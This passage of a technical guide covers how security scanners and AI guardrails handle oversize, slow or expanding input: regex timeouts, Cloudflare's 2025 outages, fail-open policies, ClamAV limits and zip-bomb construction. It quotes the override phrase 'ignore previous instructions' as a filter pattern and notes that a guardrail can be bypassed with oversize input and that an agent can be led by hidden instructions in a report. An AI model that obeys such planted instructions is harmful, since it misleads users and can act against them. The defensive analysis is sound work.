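Even with a two-second time limit, an attacker needs only two requests a second, which is less than many services allow a single user. The scanner therefore also needs to limit how many workers one user can occupy at once.

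### Timeouts that look like clean results

A PHP program can easily mistake an abandoned match for a clean result, as can a program that uses OpenResty's matching function or `RE2::Set`. PHP returns `false` when it abandons a match and `0` when it finds none, but a simple `if` statement treats them the same.

Presidio, an open-source tool that finds and masks personal data, does something similar by design. Presidio's *Add configurable timeouts to regex execution (default 60 seconds)* (2026) describes a change from March 2026, written by GitHub's coding agent Copilot and accepted by a maintainer. If a pattern times out, Presidio logs the error, skips the pattern and continues with the next. One of the new tests, for the pattern that finds international bank account numbers, is named `test_when_finditer_times_out_then_returns_empty_results`. An application gets the same empty result whether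 Presidio found no account number or the search timed out, so it may pass an account number on unmasked. Only the log records the timeout.

The change is still better than no timeout, because a slow match can no longer occupy Presidio forever. But each pattern can run for up to 60 seconds, so 30 slow patterns could take half an hour. Operators can lower the limit with a setting, though Presidio is then more likely to skip a pattern on legitimate text.

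ByteChef, a platform for automating office work, treats an unfinished match as a failure. Its guardrail also accepts custom patterns, but it limits their length and the number of characters the engine may read during a match. According to ByteChef's *Custom Regex*, if a pattern exceeds either limit, the guardrail blocks the request, or withholds the text if it was set to mask parts of it. The company argues that "silently allowing requests through a dead detector" is worse than blocking them until someone repairs the pattern.

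## Cloudflare in 2025: size limits and what happens when they are reached

Cloudflare had two large outages within three weeks at the end of 2025, neither caused by an attacker. Both involved a size limit. On 18 November, a file exceeded a limit and the software reading it crashed. On 5 December, engineers were raising a different limit so that the firewall could inspect more of each request, and a side effect of that work blocked more than a quarter of the company's HTTP traffic.

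### 18 November: a limit of 200 features

Cloudflare's bot detection gives each request a score that estimates whether a person or a program sent it, and customers use the scores to decide which requests to block. A file lists the traits of a request, called features, that the model uses to calculate the score. A database query generates a new version of the file every few minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to its whole network.

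In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince (2025), traces the outage to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The query that generated the feature file looked up a table's columns by the table's name without specifying its database. After the change, the query also returned the columns of an underlying table in a second database, so the file contained many duplicate features.

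The program that read the file reserved memory for the features in advance and allowed at most 200, although only about 60 were in use. The new file had more than 200. (Prince writes that the number of rows more than doubled, but 60 features would have had to more than triple to exceed the limit, and he does not explain the difference.) The program detected the excess and produced an error, but its developers had used `unwrap()`, a Rust function that crashes the program if an operation has failed. The cap limited memory use, but the program had no code for continuing without the new file.

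Visitors to customers' sites first saw errors at 11:28. At first, only some parts of the database produced the bad file, so the network repeatedly recovered and failed again. This led engineers to suspect an attack. They stopped distributing new files at 14:24 and sent out an old one. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all services were back to normal by 17:06.

Cloudflare's products failed in different ways:

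| Product | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the proxy that handles web traffic | returned error pages | failed closed |
| Old version of the proxy | gave every request a bot score of zero | customers who blocked bots also blocked people |
| Access, which controls logins to companies' applications | rejected new logins but kept existing sessions | failed closed for new logins |
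| Email Security | delivered mail with less accurate spam detection | failed partly open |

Cloudflare's bot scores run from 1 to 99, with low scores suggesting a bot. A score of zero means the system did not calculate one. A rule that blocks every score below 30 therefore also blocks unscored requests unless it excludes zero. Cloudflare later suggested that the proxy should have let the traffic through with a "passable classification". That would have kept sites running, but giving unscored requests an invented good score would prevent rules that look for a zero from identifying them.

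Responses also slowed down because Cloudflare's debugging systems, which automatically add information to unexpected errors, used so much processor time. After engineers restored the file, a backlog of login attempts, made worse by retries, overloaded the customer control panel. Prince promised to prevent error reports from overwhelming the system and to check Cloudflare's own configuration files as strictly as files from users.

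### 5 December: a larger buffer and a test tool

Cloudflare's firewall stores the body of a request, which carries form fields and uploaded files, in a memory buffer before inspecting it. Until December 2025, this buffer held 128 KB. In the first week of that month, a critical flaw became public in React Server Components, part of a popular framework for building websites. Next.js, another framework that uses React, accepts bodies of up to 1 MB by default, so Cloudflare began raising the buffer to 1 MB (*Cloudflare outage on December 5, 2025*, Cloudflare, 2025).

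With buffers eight times as large, a server holding 10,000 full buffers at once would need about 10.5 gigabytes of memory for them instead of 1.3. Cloudflare introduced the increase gradually, and the larger buffer did not cause the outage.

During the rollout, engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing new firewall rules did not support the larger size. They didn't need the tool at the time and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they switched it off through a system that applies changes to every server within seconds.

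The tool depended on an "execute" rule, which makes the firewall run another set of rules. Engineers had often used the off switch on other rules, but never on an "execute" rule. The firewall correctly skipped the test rules, then tried to read their results, which did not exist. The resulting error made it return an error page for every affected request. The bug had been in the old proxy's Lua code for years but was not in the new proxy, which was written in Rust.

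The outage lasted 25 minutes, from 08:47 to 09:12 UTC. It affected customers who were still on the old proxy and used Cloudflare's managed firewall rules. These customers accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic. Raising a cap can cause trouble even when the scanner has enough memory, because every other program that receives the content must support the new size.

### Choosing an input-size cap

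A scanner's input-size cap should match the largest request the protected application accepts. With a 128 KB buffer in front of an application that accepts 1 MB, seven-eighths of a maximum-size request would go unchecked. When the limits match, the scanner can reject anything longer without losing legitimate content, because the application would have refused it anyway.

An operator can also close the gap by lowering the application's limit. This often uses fewer resources than enlarging the scanner's buffer, especially if the limit varies by page. A login form needs only a few hundred bytes, even if another page on the same site accepts large photographs.

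The recommended settings for ModSecurity, an open-source web firewall, cap a whole request at 12.5 MB and everything in it except uploaded files at 128 KB (ModSecurity, 2026). Data in JSON, a common format for exchanging data between programs, counts entirely towards the smaller cap. In one example from ModSecurity's post on these limits, uploading a 103-byte file took a 325-byte request, because the sending program adds the file's name, its type and markers between the parts. A cap on the whole request therefore has to be slightly larger than the largest permitted file.

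Scanners should limit more than bytes. ModSecurity's recommended configuration also allows at most 512 levels of nesting in JSON and rejects requests with 1,000 or more arguments, because ModSecurity may have read only some of them. Whatever the unit, the scanner should count content as it arrives, because the sender's declared length can be missing or wrong. The cap also has to cover every route into the scanner. ua-parser-js, the browser-identification library discussed in *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection*, limited the length of one header but left open another route to a slow pattern.

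### Growth after the first check

Content can change size after it passes the first cap. Decoding, for example, often makes text shorter. Web forms commonly send a Chinese character as nine bytes, such as `%E4%B8%AD`, so a message of 10,000 Chinese characters arrives as 90,000 bytes. A cap on the bytes received has to allow for such messages, but 90,000 bytes could also hold 90,000 Latin letters. The scanner therefore needs a second, lower cap on the number of characters after decoding.

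Normalization can make text longer. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, can represent "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent. Normalization converts such variants to a single form, so that a pattern written with one also finds the other. Unicode has four normalization forms, and the Unicode Consortium's *Normalization* gives the largest possible growth for each:

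| Form | What it does | Maximum growth in bytes (UTF-8) | Maximum growth in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFC | combines letters and accents where possible | 3 times | 3 times |
| NFD | separates letters and accents | 3 times | 4 times |
| NFKC and NFKD | also replace ligatures and other variants with plain characters | 11 times | 18 times |

The 18-fold growth comes from a single Arabic character, U+FDFA, which stands for a whole phrase. It takes three bytes in UTF-8, and NFKC turns it into 18 characters that take 33 bytes.

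If a scanner accepts 10,000 characters and then applies NFKC, the text can grow to 180,000 characters. A pattern whose matching time grows with the square of the length would then take 324 times as long. At 100 million steps a second, that is more than five minutes instead of one second. With cubic growth, the match would take nearly two years instead of 2.8 hours. In a linear-time engine, the work would grow only 18-fold.

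A second size cap, applied after normalization, prevents this. Ordinary text hardly grows under NFC or NFKC, so the second cap can be close to the first. NFD and NFKD need a higher cap because they split each Korean syllable into two or three characters.

Images need the same two checks. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* gives maximums of 4 MB and 7,200 by 7,200 pixels for the company's image scanner. The pixel limit keeps the decoded image to about 156 million bytes. The scanner can usually read the dimensions from the start of the file and reject an oversized image before decoding it. Compressed archives can grow far more than text or images, so a scanner has to keep counting the bytes as it unpacks them.

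### What to do with oversize input

Rejecting oversize input is the simplest response. Web servers can send the standard error code, 413, before the rest of the request arrives. The disadvantage is that users cannot send legitimate large files.

A scanner can instead truncate the input and pass on only the part it inspected. Nothing unchecked gets through, but the content may no longer work or may mean something different. A truncated JSON file is usually invalid, and a contract without its last page may lack an important exception. If a language model will summarise the contract, its input should include a notice that part of the contract is missing, and the user should be told too.

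Some scanners inspect only the beginning of the content and then pass all of it on. ModSecurity's `ProcessPartial` option does this. Its developers added the option mainly for trial periods, when the firewall should observe traffic without blocking any. Leaving the rest uninspected creates a gap in protection, and ModSecurity's documentation describes the option as "not ideal from a possible evasion issue perspective".

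Finally, a scanner can split the input into pieces and inspect them all. This lets it check long content with limited memory for each piece, but it will miss a match that crosses a boundary unless the pieces overlap.

### How much the pieces should overlap

If the longest possible match has *L* characters, an overlap of *L* − 1 characters is enough. For example, if each piece has ten characters and the longest match has four, an overlap of three gives pieces that cover characters 1–10, 8–17, 15–24 and so on. A four-character match that starts at character 7 fits inside the first piece, and one that starts at character 8 fits inside the second.

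In general, if each piece has *P* characters, a new one starts every *P* − *L* + 1 characters. The last piece to start at or before the beginning of a match then contains the whole match. The match begins at most *P* − *L* characters after the start of that piece, since otherwise the next piece would already have started, so at least *L* characters are left for it. A smaller overlap can miss matches. With an overlap of two in the example, the pieces cover 1–10 and 9–18, and neither contains all of a match at 8–11.

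The bounded version of the earlier prompt-injection filter, `ignore.{0,50}previous.{0,50}instructions`, matches at most 6 + 50 + 8 + 50 + 12 = 126 characters, so consecutive pieces of the text must overlap by 125 characters. The table shows the extra work of scanning a 100,000-character text in pieces of 10,000.

| Longest match | Overlap | Pieces | Extra characters to scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 (gaps of up to 50) | 125 | 11 | 1,250 (1.25%) |
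| 1,026 (gaps of up to 500) | 1,025 | 12 | 11,275 (11%) |
| 5,000 | 4,999 | 19 | 89,982 (90%) |

Splitting the text can save time when a pattern is slow. If the work grows with the square of the length, then at 100 million steps a second the 11 pieces in the first row take about ten seconds in total, while the undivided text takes 100 seconds.

The guarantee doesn't hold for a pattern with `.*`, which has no longest match, so no fixed overlap is always enough. A linear-time engine that can pause between pieces avoids the problem, because it only has to keep its current list of places in the pattern and continue with the next piece. Patterns that check neighbouring characters, for instance to confirm that a word has ended, need those characters in the overlap too.

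The scanner should also normalize the text before splitting it. The Unicode Consortium warns that joining two normalized texts can produce one that is not normalized. For example, an accent at the start of the second text may need to combine with a letter at the end of the first. Normalizing the pieces separately can cause the same problem at each boundary.

Overlap gives no such guarantee for a classifier, whose output depends on the meaning of the text. An instruction may be harmful only when combined with a paragraph several pages earlier, so each piece may look harmless on its own. Splitting also increases false alarms if one flagged piece blocks the whole text. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 10% of harmless texts that are split into 11 pieces.

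The number of pieces also needs a limit. API7's *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* describes a gateway that sends text to Microsoft's scanner in pieces of up to 10,000 characters, one after another. Each call has a timeout, but the gateway doesn't limit the number of pieces or the total time. If each call takes 0.2 seconds, a million characters take 20 seconds.

Splitting costs money too. According to LiteLLM's *Azure Content Safety Guardrail*, Microsoft bills each piece in units of 1,000 characters, rounded up. The sample settings use a price of $0.38 per 1,000 units, so scanning a million-character document would cost at least 38 cents. A sender who submits 10,000 such documents would run up a bill of at least $3,800.

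### Limits in four products

The documented limits of two firewalls and two AI content-safety services vary widely:

| Product | Main limits | Response to longer input |
|---|---|---|
| AWS WAF, Amazon's web firewall | first 8 KB of a body for some services, 16 to 64 KB for others | depends on each rule |
| ModSecurity | 12.5 MB per request, 128 KB without files | rejects it by default |
| Google Model Armor | 65,536 tokens for prompt injection, about 130,000 for sensitive data | reports that it skipped the check |
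| Azure AI Content Safety (attack detection) | 10,000 characters for the prompt and 10,000 for up to five documents | returns an error |

In AWS WAF, each rule that inspects a body has one of three settings for oversize requests. "Continue" inspects the part within the limit, "Match" treats the request as matching the rule, and "No match" treats it as not matching. Customers must choose a setting when they use the AWS web console, but rules set up any other way default to "Continue". If the firewall then allows the request, the application receives all of it, including the uninspected part.

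"Match" blocks an oversize request only if the rule's action is to block. If the rule allows matching requests, "Match" lets the oversize request through. AWS recommends allowing the specific oversize requests that the application needs and blocking the rest. Customers can raise the 16 KB limit, but AWS's *Body* notes that this costs extra.

ModSecurity's recommended configuration starts in a mode that only detects attacks. This mode is less strict than the firewall's default suggests, because it automatically switches to partial inspection for requests over 12.5 MB. But it still rejects requests that exceed the 128 KB cap, which defeats the purpose of a passive trial. The developers were discussing a fix in February 2026.

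By default, ModSecurity also treats outgoing pages differently from incoming requests. It inspects the first 512 KB of a long page and lets the rest through, which the configuration file describes as "somewhat less secure" but harmless to legitimate pages. This is reasonable because outgoing pages come from the operator's own application. A very long page is more likely to be a report than an attack, although it could still contain leaked data.

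Google has made the limits of Model Armor, its guardrail service for language models, more explicit. An earlier version of the documentation gave a limit of 2,000 tokens for prompt injection detection and warned that longer input would reduce accuracy without causing an error. The documented limit later rose to 10,000 tokens and is now 65,536. If a filter finds nothing in a text over the limit, it returns `EXECUTION_SKIPPED` instead of `NO_MATCH_FOUND`, so an application can tell that the check was incomplete. Model Armor also skips files over 4 MB and checks only the first 256 web addresses in a text.

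The calling program still has to act on the result. LiteLLM, a gateway between applications and language models, blocks attachments over Model Armor's 4 MB limit by default, according to a copy of LiteLLM's documentation. But Google's Vertex AI platform may continue without Model Armor if the service is unavailable. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* therefore warns that a normal answer from the model doesn't prove that a check ran, and recommends logging skipped checks separately from checks that found nothing.

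Microsoft leaves customers to split long input themselves. *Prompt Shields*, an older Microsoft page about the attack detector, says that input over the limit produces an error. An application that ignores the error and continues will fail open.

### The case for failing open

On the day of the December outage, Cloudflare promised to fail open more often. If a configuration file was corrupt or exceeded a limit, its software would log the error and either return to a known good state or "pass traffic without scoring". Some services would probably let customers choose between failing open and failing closed.

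Whether this is a good policy depends on how many unchecked items are malicious and how much damage they do. Suppose a share *p* of them is malicious, each malicious item that gets through costs *D* on average, and each harmless item blocked costs *B*. Failing open costs *pD* per item and failing closed costs (1 − *p*)*B*, so failing open is cheaper if *p* is less than *B*/(*B* + *D*). If a blocked customer costs a shop $1 and a successful attack costs $10,000, failing open is cheaper when fewer than about one in 10,000 unchecked items are malicious.

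Cloudflare's case for failing open relies partly on *p* being small. This is plausible for a faulty configuration file, which affects all requests regardless of content, because almost all requests are harmless. It is much less plausible when the content itself stops the scan, because an attacker can deliberately send a document that is too long or too slow to check. Such documents are therefore more likely than average to be malicious. Cloudflare's promise covers only configuration errors, and the argument for it does not extend to oversize requests.

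Even after a configuration error, *p* may not stay small for long. *The Cloudflare Outage May Be a Security Roadmap* (Krebs on Security, 2025) describes customers who kept their sites running on 18 November by routing traffic around Cloudflare. Aaron Turner of the advisory firm IANS Research estimated that several high-profile sites went without Cloudflare's protection for about eight hours. Attackers could see the change in public address records and might have attacked then. One company Turner was working with had a huge increase in log entries and was still trying to separate attacks from noise. The article reports no confirmed break-in, so it shows that the risk existed but not how large it was.

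Cloudflare's policy also assumes that *D* is moderate, for instance because the application has its own defences. Turner doubts this, pointing out that developers may have neglected SQL injection defences because Cloudflare was already blocking such attacks. The damage also depends on which check is missing. Without bot scores, a site may get more automated visitors, whereas a firewall rule may be the only protection for an unpatched flaw. If the firewall had failed open on 5 December, sites would have stayed online, but possibly without the rules against the React flaw. That would have been better for customers who had already installed the React update and worse for those who had not.

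The harm from blocking, *B*, also varies. An online shop loses sales every minute it is unreachable. For a service like Access, letting anyone into a company's internal applications would usually be worse than locking employees out for a few hours.

Security guidance tends to treat failing open as a flaw. OWASP's 2025 list for web applications (separate from its list for language models) has a new category for mishandled errors. According to Authgear's *OWASP Top 10 2025*, this category includes programs that fail open. The criticism is strongest when nobody chose the behaviour. An operator who has compared the risks of failing open and failing closed, and who logs every unchecked item, is in a better position than one who discovers the default during an outage.

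### Alternatives to both

By May 2026, Cloudflare had adopted a more cautious policy called "fail stale", in which its systems keep using the last working configuration when a new one is unusable. If that is impossible, they fail open or closed depending on the product, and bot detection would fail open. Failing stale is clearly better than failing open or closed, because an old configuration may miss the newest bots but still catches the rest. The policy doesn't help with a document the scanner has never seen, because there is no earlier verdict to use.

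For such a document, the scanner can postpone the decision. A mail server can hold a message in quarantine until a slower scan finishes or a person reviews it, since most people do not expect email to arrive instantly. The slower scan should have its own workers and time limit so that difficult files don't delay ordinary ones. The quarantine also needs a size limit, or an attacker could fill the disk. Postponement is less useful for web pages, because a visitor will not wait for a second scan.

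If a classifier cannot process a long text in time, another option is to search all of it for known attack phrases with a linear-time engine, which may still finish in time. This search will miss attacks with unfamiliar wording, so a text that passes it should not count as fully approved.

An application can also base the decision on how the content will be used. It might let an AI agent summarise an unchecked report for the user who uploaded it, but not send email or make payments after reading it. If the report contains a hidden instruction, the agent may produce a misleading summary, but it cannot transfer money. The restriction must last as long as the report is in the agent's context window, because the agent could otherwise follow the instruction at a later step.

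## ClamAV and decompression bombs

Archives can grow far more when decompressed than text does when normalized, in extreme cases by a factor of millions, so a cap on the incoming file's size gives little protection.

A virus scanner still has to unpack files. ClamAV, an open-source scanner from Cisco's Talos group, recognises many malicious files by known sequences of bytes. Compression replaces these with other bytes, so a scan of the archive alone would miss a virus inside it. ClamAV therefore opens archives, office documents, PDFs, emails and compressed programs, and scans every file inside. Operators can turn off archive unpacking, but ClamAV then searches only the compressed bytes.

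### How far a file can expand

Most ZIP archives use the DEFLATE compression method, which also appears in PDFs and web traffic. DEFLATE replaces repeated data with references such as "copy 20 bytes, starting 300 bytes back". Each reference can copy at most 258 bytes and takes at least two bits, one for the length and one for the distance. One compressed byte can therefore hold at most four references, which produce 4 × 258 = 1,032 bytes, so DEFLATE's expansion ratio cannot exceed 1,032 to 1.

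Only trivial data comes close to this maximum. *Technical Details*, from the documentation of the widely used DEFLATE library zlib, reports that 50 MB of zeros shrank to about 49 KB, while typical compression ratios are between 2:1 and 5:1. Even at the maximum, a 10 MB attachment would expand to about 10 GB, a large amount that an operator could still plan for.

Nested archives get past the maximum. The compressed form of a long run of zeros is itself repetitive, so compressing it again makes it smaller still. The best-known example, 42.zip, is a 42 KB file with six layers of archives. Most programs unpack only the outermost layer, which yields 0.6 MB. A virus scanner has to keep unpacking, because malware could be in any layer, and all six layers together expand to 4.5 petabytes (4.5 million gigabytes).

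In 2019 David Fifield showed in *A better zip bomb* how to exceed the maximum with a single layer. The table gives the sizes from his paper.

| File | Compressed size | After unpacking once | After unpacking every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42.zip | 42 KB | 0.6 MB | 4.5 petabytes |
| zbsm.zip (overlapping entries) | 42 KB | 5.5 GB | 5.5 GB |
| zblg.zip (overlapping entries) | 9.9 MB | 281 terabytes | 281 terabytes |
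| zbxl.zip (overlapping entries, 64-bit format) | 46 MB | 4.5 petabytes | 4.5 petabytes |
| Cox's self-containing archive | 440 bytes | 440 bytes | infinite |

The last file contains an exact copy of itself. Unpacking it once is harmless, but a scanner that opens every archive it finds will never finish.

### Overlapping entries

A ZIP archive ends with a directory that lists each file and the position where its data starts. Several entries can point to the same data. Suppose a block of 1,000 bytes expands to 1 MB. The first file that uses it takes up 1,078 bytes, including its headers. Each further file adds a 47-byte directory entry and 1 MB of output, so with many entries the ratio of output to archive size approaches 21,277 to 1.

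Some programs reject such an archive, because each file also has a local header in front of its data, and a shared header cannot contain every file's name. Fifield therefore gave each file its own header and placed all the headers in a row before the shared block. When a program unpacks the first file, it reaches the headers of all the others before the shared block. Fifield put each of those headers in an uncompressed DEFLATE block, so the program copies the header into the output unchanged and continues to the shared block.

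In zbsm.zip, 250 files share a block of 21,179 bytes that expands to 21.8 MB. The block takes up about half of the archive and the headers take up the rest, and an almost even split gives the largest output. Doubling the archive's size makes room for twice as many files and a shared block twice as large, so the output quadruples. Ignoring file names, Fifield derives an output of about 1,032 × *n*²/324 bytes for an archive of *n* bytes. For zbsm.zip's 42,374 bytes, this gives 5.7 GB, slightly more than its actual output.

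A program can detect these bombs by checking for overlapping entries, but Fifield warns that this does not make untrusted archives safe, since other bombs have no overlaps. The unpacking program also has to do the check itself, because ZIP has no single agreed method for finding the directory, and a separate filter may find a different directory and therefore different files. The same ambiguity could let an attacker show a scanner harmless files and the recipient malicious ones.

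### Entity expansion in XML

An XML document can expand enormously even if it isn't compressed. XML lets a document define abbreviations, called entities, and use one entity in the definition of another. If the first entity stands for ten characters and each of nine further entities repeats the previous one ten times, the last entity stands for 10 × 10⁹ = 10 billion characters, although all ten definitions fit into less than a kilobyte.

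Exponential entity expansion matters for office documents because they consist largely of XML files. A limit on unpacked bytes does not stop the attack, because the XML file is still tiny after unpacking and its contents grow only when a parser replaces the entities. The parser therefore needs its own limit or a setting that forbids entity definitions, and many parsers now have one or the other. pypdf's *Security*, part of the documentation of a Python library for reading PDFs, says the attack should no longer work in recent versions of Python built with recent versions of Expat, an XML parser.

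### ClamAV's limits

The table shows the main limits in ClamAV's *clamd.conf*, the manual for the scanner's background service.

| Setting | What it limits | Default | What it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| `MaxScanSize` | all data scanned for one input | 400 MB | many files of moderate size |
| `MaxFileSize` | any single file, inside or outside an archive | 100 MB | one enormous file |
| `MaxRecursion` | depth of nesting | 17 | archives that contain themselves |
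| `MaxFiles` | files within one container | 10,000 | huge numbers of tiny or empty files |
| `MaxScanTime` | time for the whole scan | 2 minutes | files that are slow to parse or search |

`MaxScanSize` limits the total data scanned across an archive and everything inside it, so a 1 MB uncompressed archive that holds one 1 MB file counts as 2 MB.

Each bomb tends to stay within most of the limits. The 250 files in zbsm.zip are about 22 MB each and only one level deep, so the limits on file size, file count and depth have no effect, but their total size passes the 400 MB limit before the twentieth file. The six layers of 42.zip are also well within the depth limit, so the limit on total size has to stop that file too. Only the depth limit helps against Cox's archive, because 17 copies of it total about 7 KB.

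The time limit is the newest of these defences. Shortly after Fifield published his files, Böck (2019), in *clamav*, reported that they caused extreme processor use and very long scans. In the background service, scanning continued even after the user interrupted it. ClamAV then introduced the two-minute limit to prevent denial of service from excessively long scans.

The two-minute limit is approximate. ClamAV developer Valerie Snyder told a user in 2021 that the program checks the time periodically and may be busy unpacking or parsing between checks. She would have preferred a separate process that watches the scan and stops it on time. The limit is also long enough that an attacker could tie up the service. It runs ten scans at once by default, so an attacker whose files each take two minutes to scan can occupy all ten by sending five files a minute.

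Even with the 400 MB limit, a small archive can force a lot of scanning: by Fifield's formula, about 11 KB is enough to reach the limit. Anyone who scans only small documents should therefore lower it, as with a claims assistant that receives reports of a few megabytes.

### The verdict at a limit

By default, ClamAV fails open when a file exceeds one of these limits. According to *clamscan*, ClamAV's manual for its command-line scanner, the scanner stops at the size limit and marks the file "OK". The scanner's built-in help, quoted in Snyder's *Adds missing clamscan --max-scantime documentation*, describes files over the time limit as "skipped and assumed clean".

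An operator can change this with the `AlertExceedsMax` setting. ClamAV then reports `Heuristics.Limits.Exceeded` and counts the file as a detection, although the manual warns that this "does not imply infection". The calling program has to recognise the name and treat the file as unchecked. Otherwise a script that uses the `--remove` option to delete infected files could delete a harmless backup because it is large.

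The manual mentions this alert only for the limits on file size, total size and depth. Snyder wrote in *A MAJOR problem with "remote" scanning using ClamAV* in December 2025 that the time limit also adds an alert. She believed that when a file would push the total past `MaxScanSize`, ClamAV skips it and continues with smaller files instead of ending the scan. This is better than stopping, but an attacker can still use up the limit with padding and put the malicious file last. Padding made of zeros compresses to only about a kilobyte per megabyte. With the default settings, ClamAV would report "OK".

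Exceeding some limits produces no verdict. The discussion began when a user, Paul Kosinski, sent a 170 MB file to ClamAV over a network and got only a "Broken Pipe" error after about 105 MB. Snyder suspected a separate 100 MB limit on files sent this way. The calling program must treat a broken connection as an unfinished scan too.

### Faults in ClamAV's parsers

A limit works only if every parser checks it, and ClamAV has parsers for dozens of formats, some of them decades old. Its July, August and November 2026 releases fixed 25 numbered vulnerabilities, many of them memory errors.

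Two flaws that ClamAV (2026) fixed on 18 November show how a file can get around the limits. The first, CVE-2026-76516, involved XAR, an archive format used mainly on Apple computers. ClamAV enforced its limits on file count and total size only after writing the extracted files to disk, so a crafted archive could fill the temporary storage.

The second, CVE-2026-76414, concerned CHM, an old format for Windows help files. A CHM file contains a directory whose parts refer to one another. In a crafted file, these references could form a circle, which ClamAV would follow forever. Nothing expanded, so the size limits did not stop the loop, and it evidently never reached a point where ClamAV checked the time.

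ClamAV's developers twice fixed the parser for InstallShield archives, which hold installation programs. In July they closed a way around the extraction limits that had existed since 2009. In November they made the parser obey the time limit, because a malformed archive could still occupy a worker. In March ClamAV (2026) had fixed a flaw in the HTML parser that could crash the scanner, along with a possible endless loop on some JPEG images.

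People are searching harder for flaws in ClamAV, so the large number of fixes does not necessarily mean that it has become less reliable. Three of the July findings came from the security company Trail of Bits in collaboration with Anthropic. But a scanner with so many parsers probably has more such flaws, so an operator should also limit its resources from outside.

### A safe way to unpack

Fifield recommends running the parser in a sandbox that limits its time, memory and disk space. Inside the sandbox, the unpacking program should still keep its own count, because a program that stops itself can report why. A safe routine works as follows:

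1. Start a separate process with a memory limit and a deadline. Give it a temporary folder with a fixed amount of disk space.
2. Ignore the sizes that the archive declares for its files, because the sender can write any number there. The program may reject a file whose declared size is too large, but must never accept one because its declared size is small.
3. Unpack in small pieces, and limit the output of each piece as well as the input. A 64 KB piece of compressed data can expand to 66 MB.
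4. Subtract every piece of output from a single byte budget before storing it. All files and all layers share this budget, including the output of XML parsers and image decoders.
5. Count the files and the nesting depth across the whole upload. Empty files use none of the byte budget, and an archive that contains itself uses very little.
6. If any count reaches its limit, stop the whole job and report the upload as unfinished, with a result that no caller can confuse with "clean".
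7. Let the parent process delete the temporary folder, since a process that the operating system has killed cannot clean up after itself.

The third step needs little memory. According to the zlib project, its decompressor typically uses no more than 40 KB. A program usually runs out of memory because it collects all the output before inspecting it.

### Why the layers must share a budget

Suppose a scanner limits each archive separately, letting it expand to at most 100 MB and at most 100 times its own size. An attacker uploads a 1 MB archive that holds 100 archives of 1 MB each. Each of these holds another 100 archives of 1 MB, and each of those expands to 100 MB of zeros.

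| Layer | Archives to unpack | Output of the layer | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 MB | 100 MB |
| 2 | 100 | 10 GB | 10.1 GB |
| 3 | 10,000 | 1 TB | 1.01 TB |

Every archive is within both limits, yet the 1 MB upload expands to about a terabyte, because the permitted ratio of 100 applies at each of three layers and 100³ is a million. Forbidding a fourth layer would prevent further growth, but a terabyte is already far too much.

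With a shared budget of 400 MB, the first archive uses 100 MB and the next three use the remaining 300 MB. The scanner stops at the fifth, whichever order it unpacks them in. Adding layers or files does not change the total.

### False alarms from ratio limits

Some programs look for decompression bombs by their expansion ratio. Apache POI, a Java library for reading Microsoft Office files, treats a document as a bomb if any part of it compresses to less than 1% of its original size, as Apache POI's *Package org.apache.poi.openxml4j.util* explains. That limit is a ratio of 100:1, far above the typical 2:1 to 5:1, but a harmless spreadsheet with thousands of nearly identical rows can exceed it.

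The ratio is also a poor measure of harm. A 12 KB worksheet that expands to 1.5 MB has a ratio of 125, so a limit of 100 would block it, though computers can easily handle 1.5 MB. A 30 MB file that expands 90-fold stays within the limit but produces 2.7 GB.

Apache Tika, a Java toolkit that extracts text from many file formats, reduces the false alarms with a threshold. According to Apache Tika's *Class SecureContentHandler*, it compares the number of characters extracted with the number of bytes read only once the output has reached a minimum length, so a short document that compresses well passes. The check gives less protection against data that expands without producing text, such as images, because it counts only extracted characters. Tika also limits the nesting of XML elements and of archives.

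Even with the threshold, legitimate files sometimes trigger the check. CoreMedia, whose content management software uses Tika, tells customers who get false alarms that they can adjust the check or turn it off. Raising the threshold is safer than turning the check off.

A ratio limit is best used as an early warning alongside a limit on total output. The DevExpress document library has both. By default, it allows 2 GB and a ratio of 100 for each file in an archive, and 4 GB for all files together. POI also limits the size of each part, but in an older version of its source code, on code.yawk.at, the default is 4 GB, which stopped almost nothing because an ordinary ZIP archive can't declare a larger size for one file.

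### Documents and web pages for language models

A chatbot that accepts Word, Excel or PowerPoint files is opening ZIP archives, though the company that built it may not think of it that way. A PDF usually stores its text and images in compressed blocks called streams. The library that unpacks these files runs before any guardrail, so an attacker can overload the system at this stage.

pypdf is one of the libraries that Python programs use for this. A PDF can specify several decompression steps, one after another, for the same stream. In August 2025, OSV's *PyPDF's Manipulated FlateDecode streams can exhaust RAM* (2025) described how a chain of DEFLATE steps could use up a computer's memory. If the chain was in the file's index, merely opening the PDF was enough. pypdf's developers responded with an output limit. In openSUSE's *CVE-2025-55197.patch*, which applies the repair to an older version,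 the program asks zlib for at most 75 million bytes and raises an error if any compressed data is left over.

At first, the limit covered only one compression method. In November 2025, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66019* (2025), a stream using the older LZW method could still take up to 1 GB of memory. pypdf's *Security* now gives a limit of 75 MB for both methods and for one image format. These limits apply to each stream separately, so a PDF with 100 streams could stay within them and still produce 7.5 GB of data. A program that reads untrusted PDFs therefore needs its own limit for the whole document.

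Several later flaws in pypdf came from relying on values declared in the file. OSV's *CVE-2026-41314* (2026) describes how an image with very large declared dimensions could exhaust memory. GitLab's *GHSA-jm82-fx9c-mx94* (2026) reports that pypdf sometimes did not apply its limit on a stream's declared length when the file declared no length. The developers fixed these flaws in April and June 2026.

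Vulners' *CVE-2026-49461 pypdf* describes how a PDF page element that referred to itself could use a large amount of memory during text extraction, much like an archive that contains itself. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-27026* (2026), pypdf tried to recover damaged compressed streams byte by byte, which could take a very long time.

AI agents face a similar risk when they fetch web pages, because web servers often compress their responses and the program that receives a page unpacks it automatically. Many Python programs use the urllib3 library for this. In December 2025, urllib3's developers fixed two flaws, both rated 8.9 out of 10 for severity (Coopersmith, 2025, *CVE-2025-66418 & CVE-2025-66471 fixed in urllib3 2.6.0*, posted to a security mailing list).

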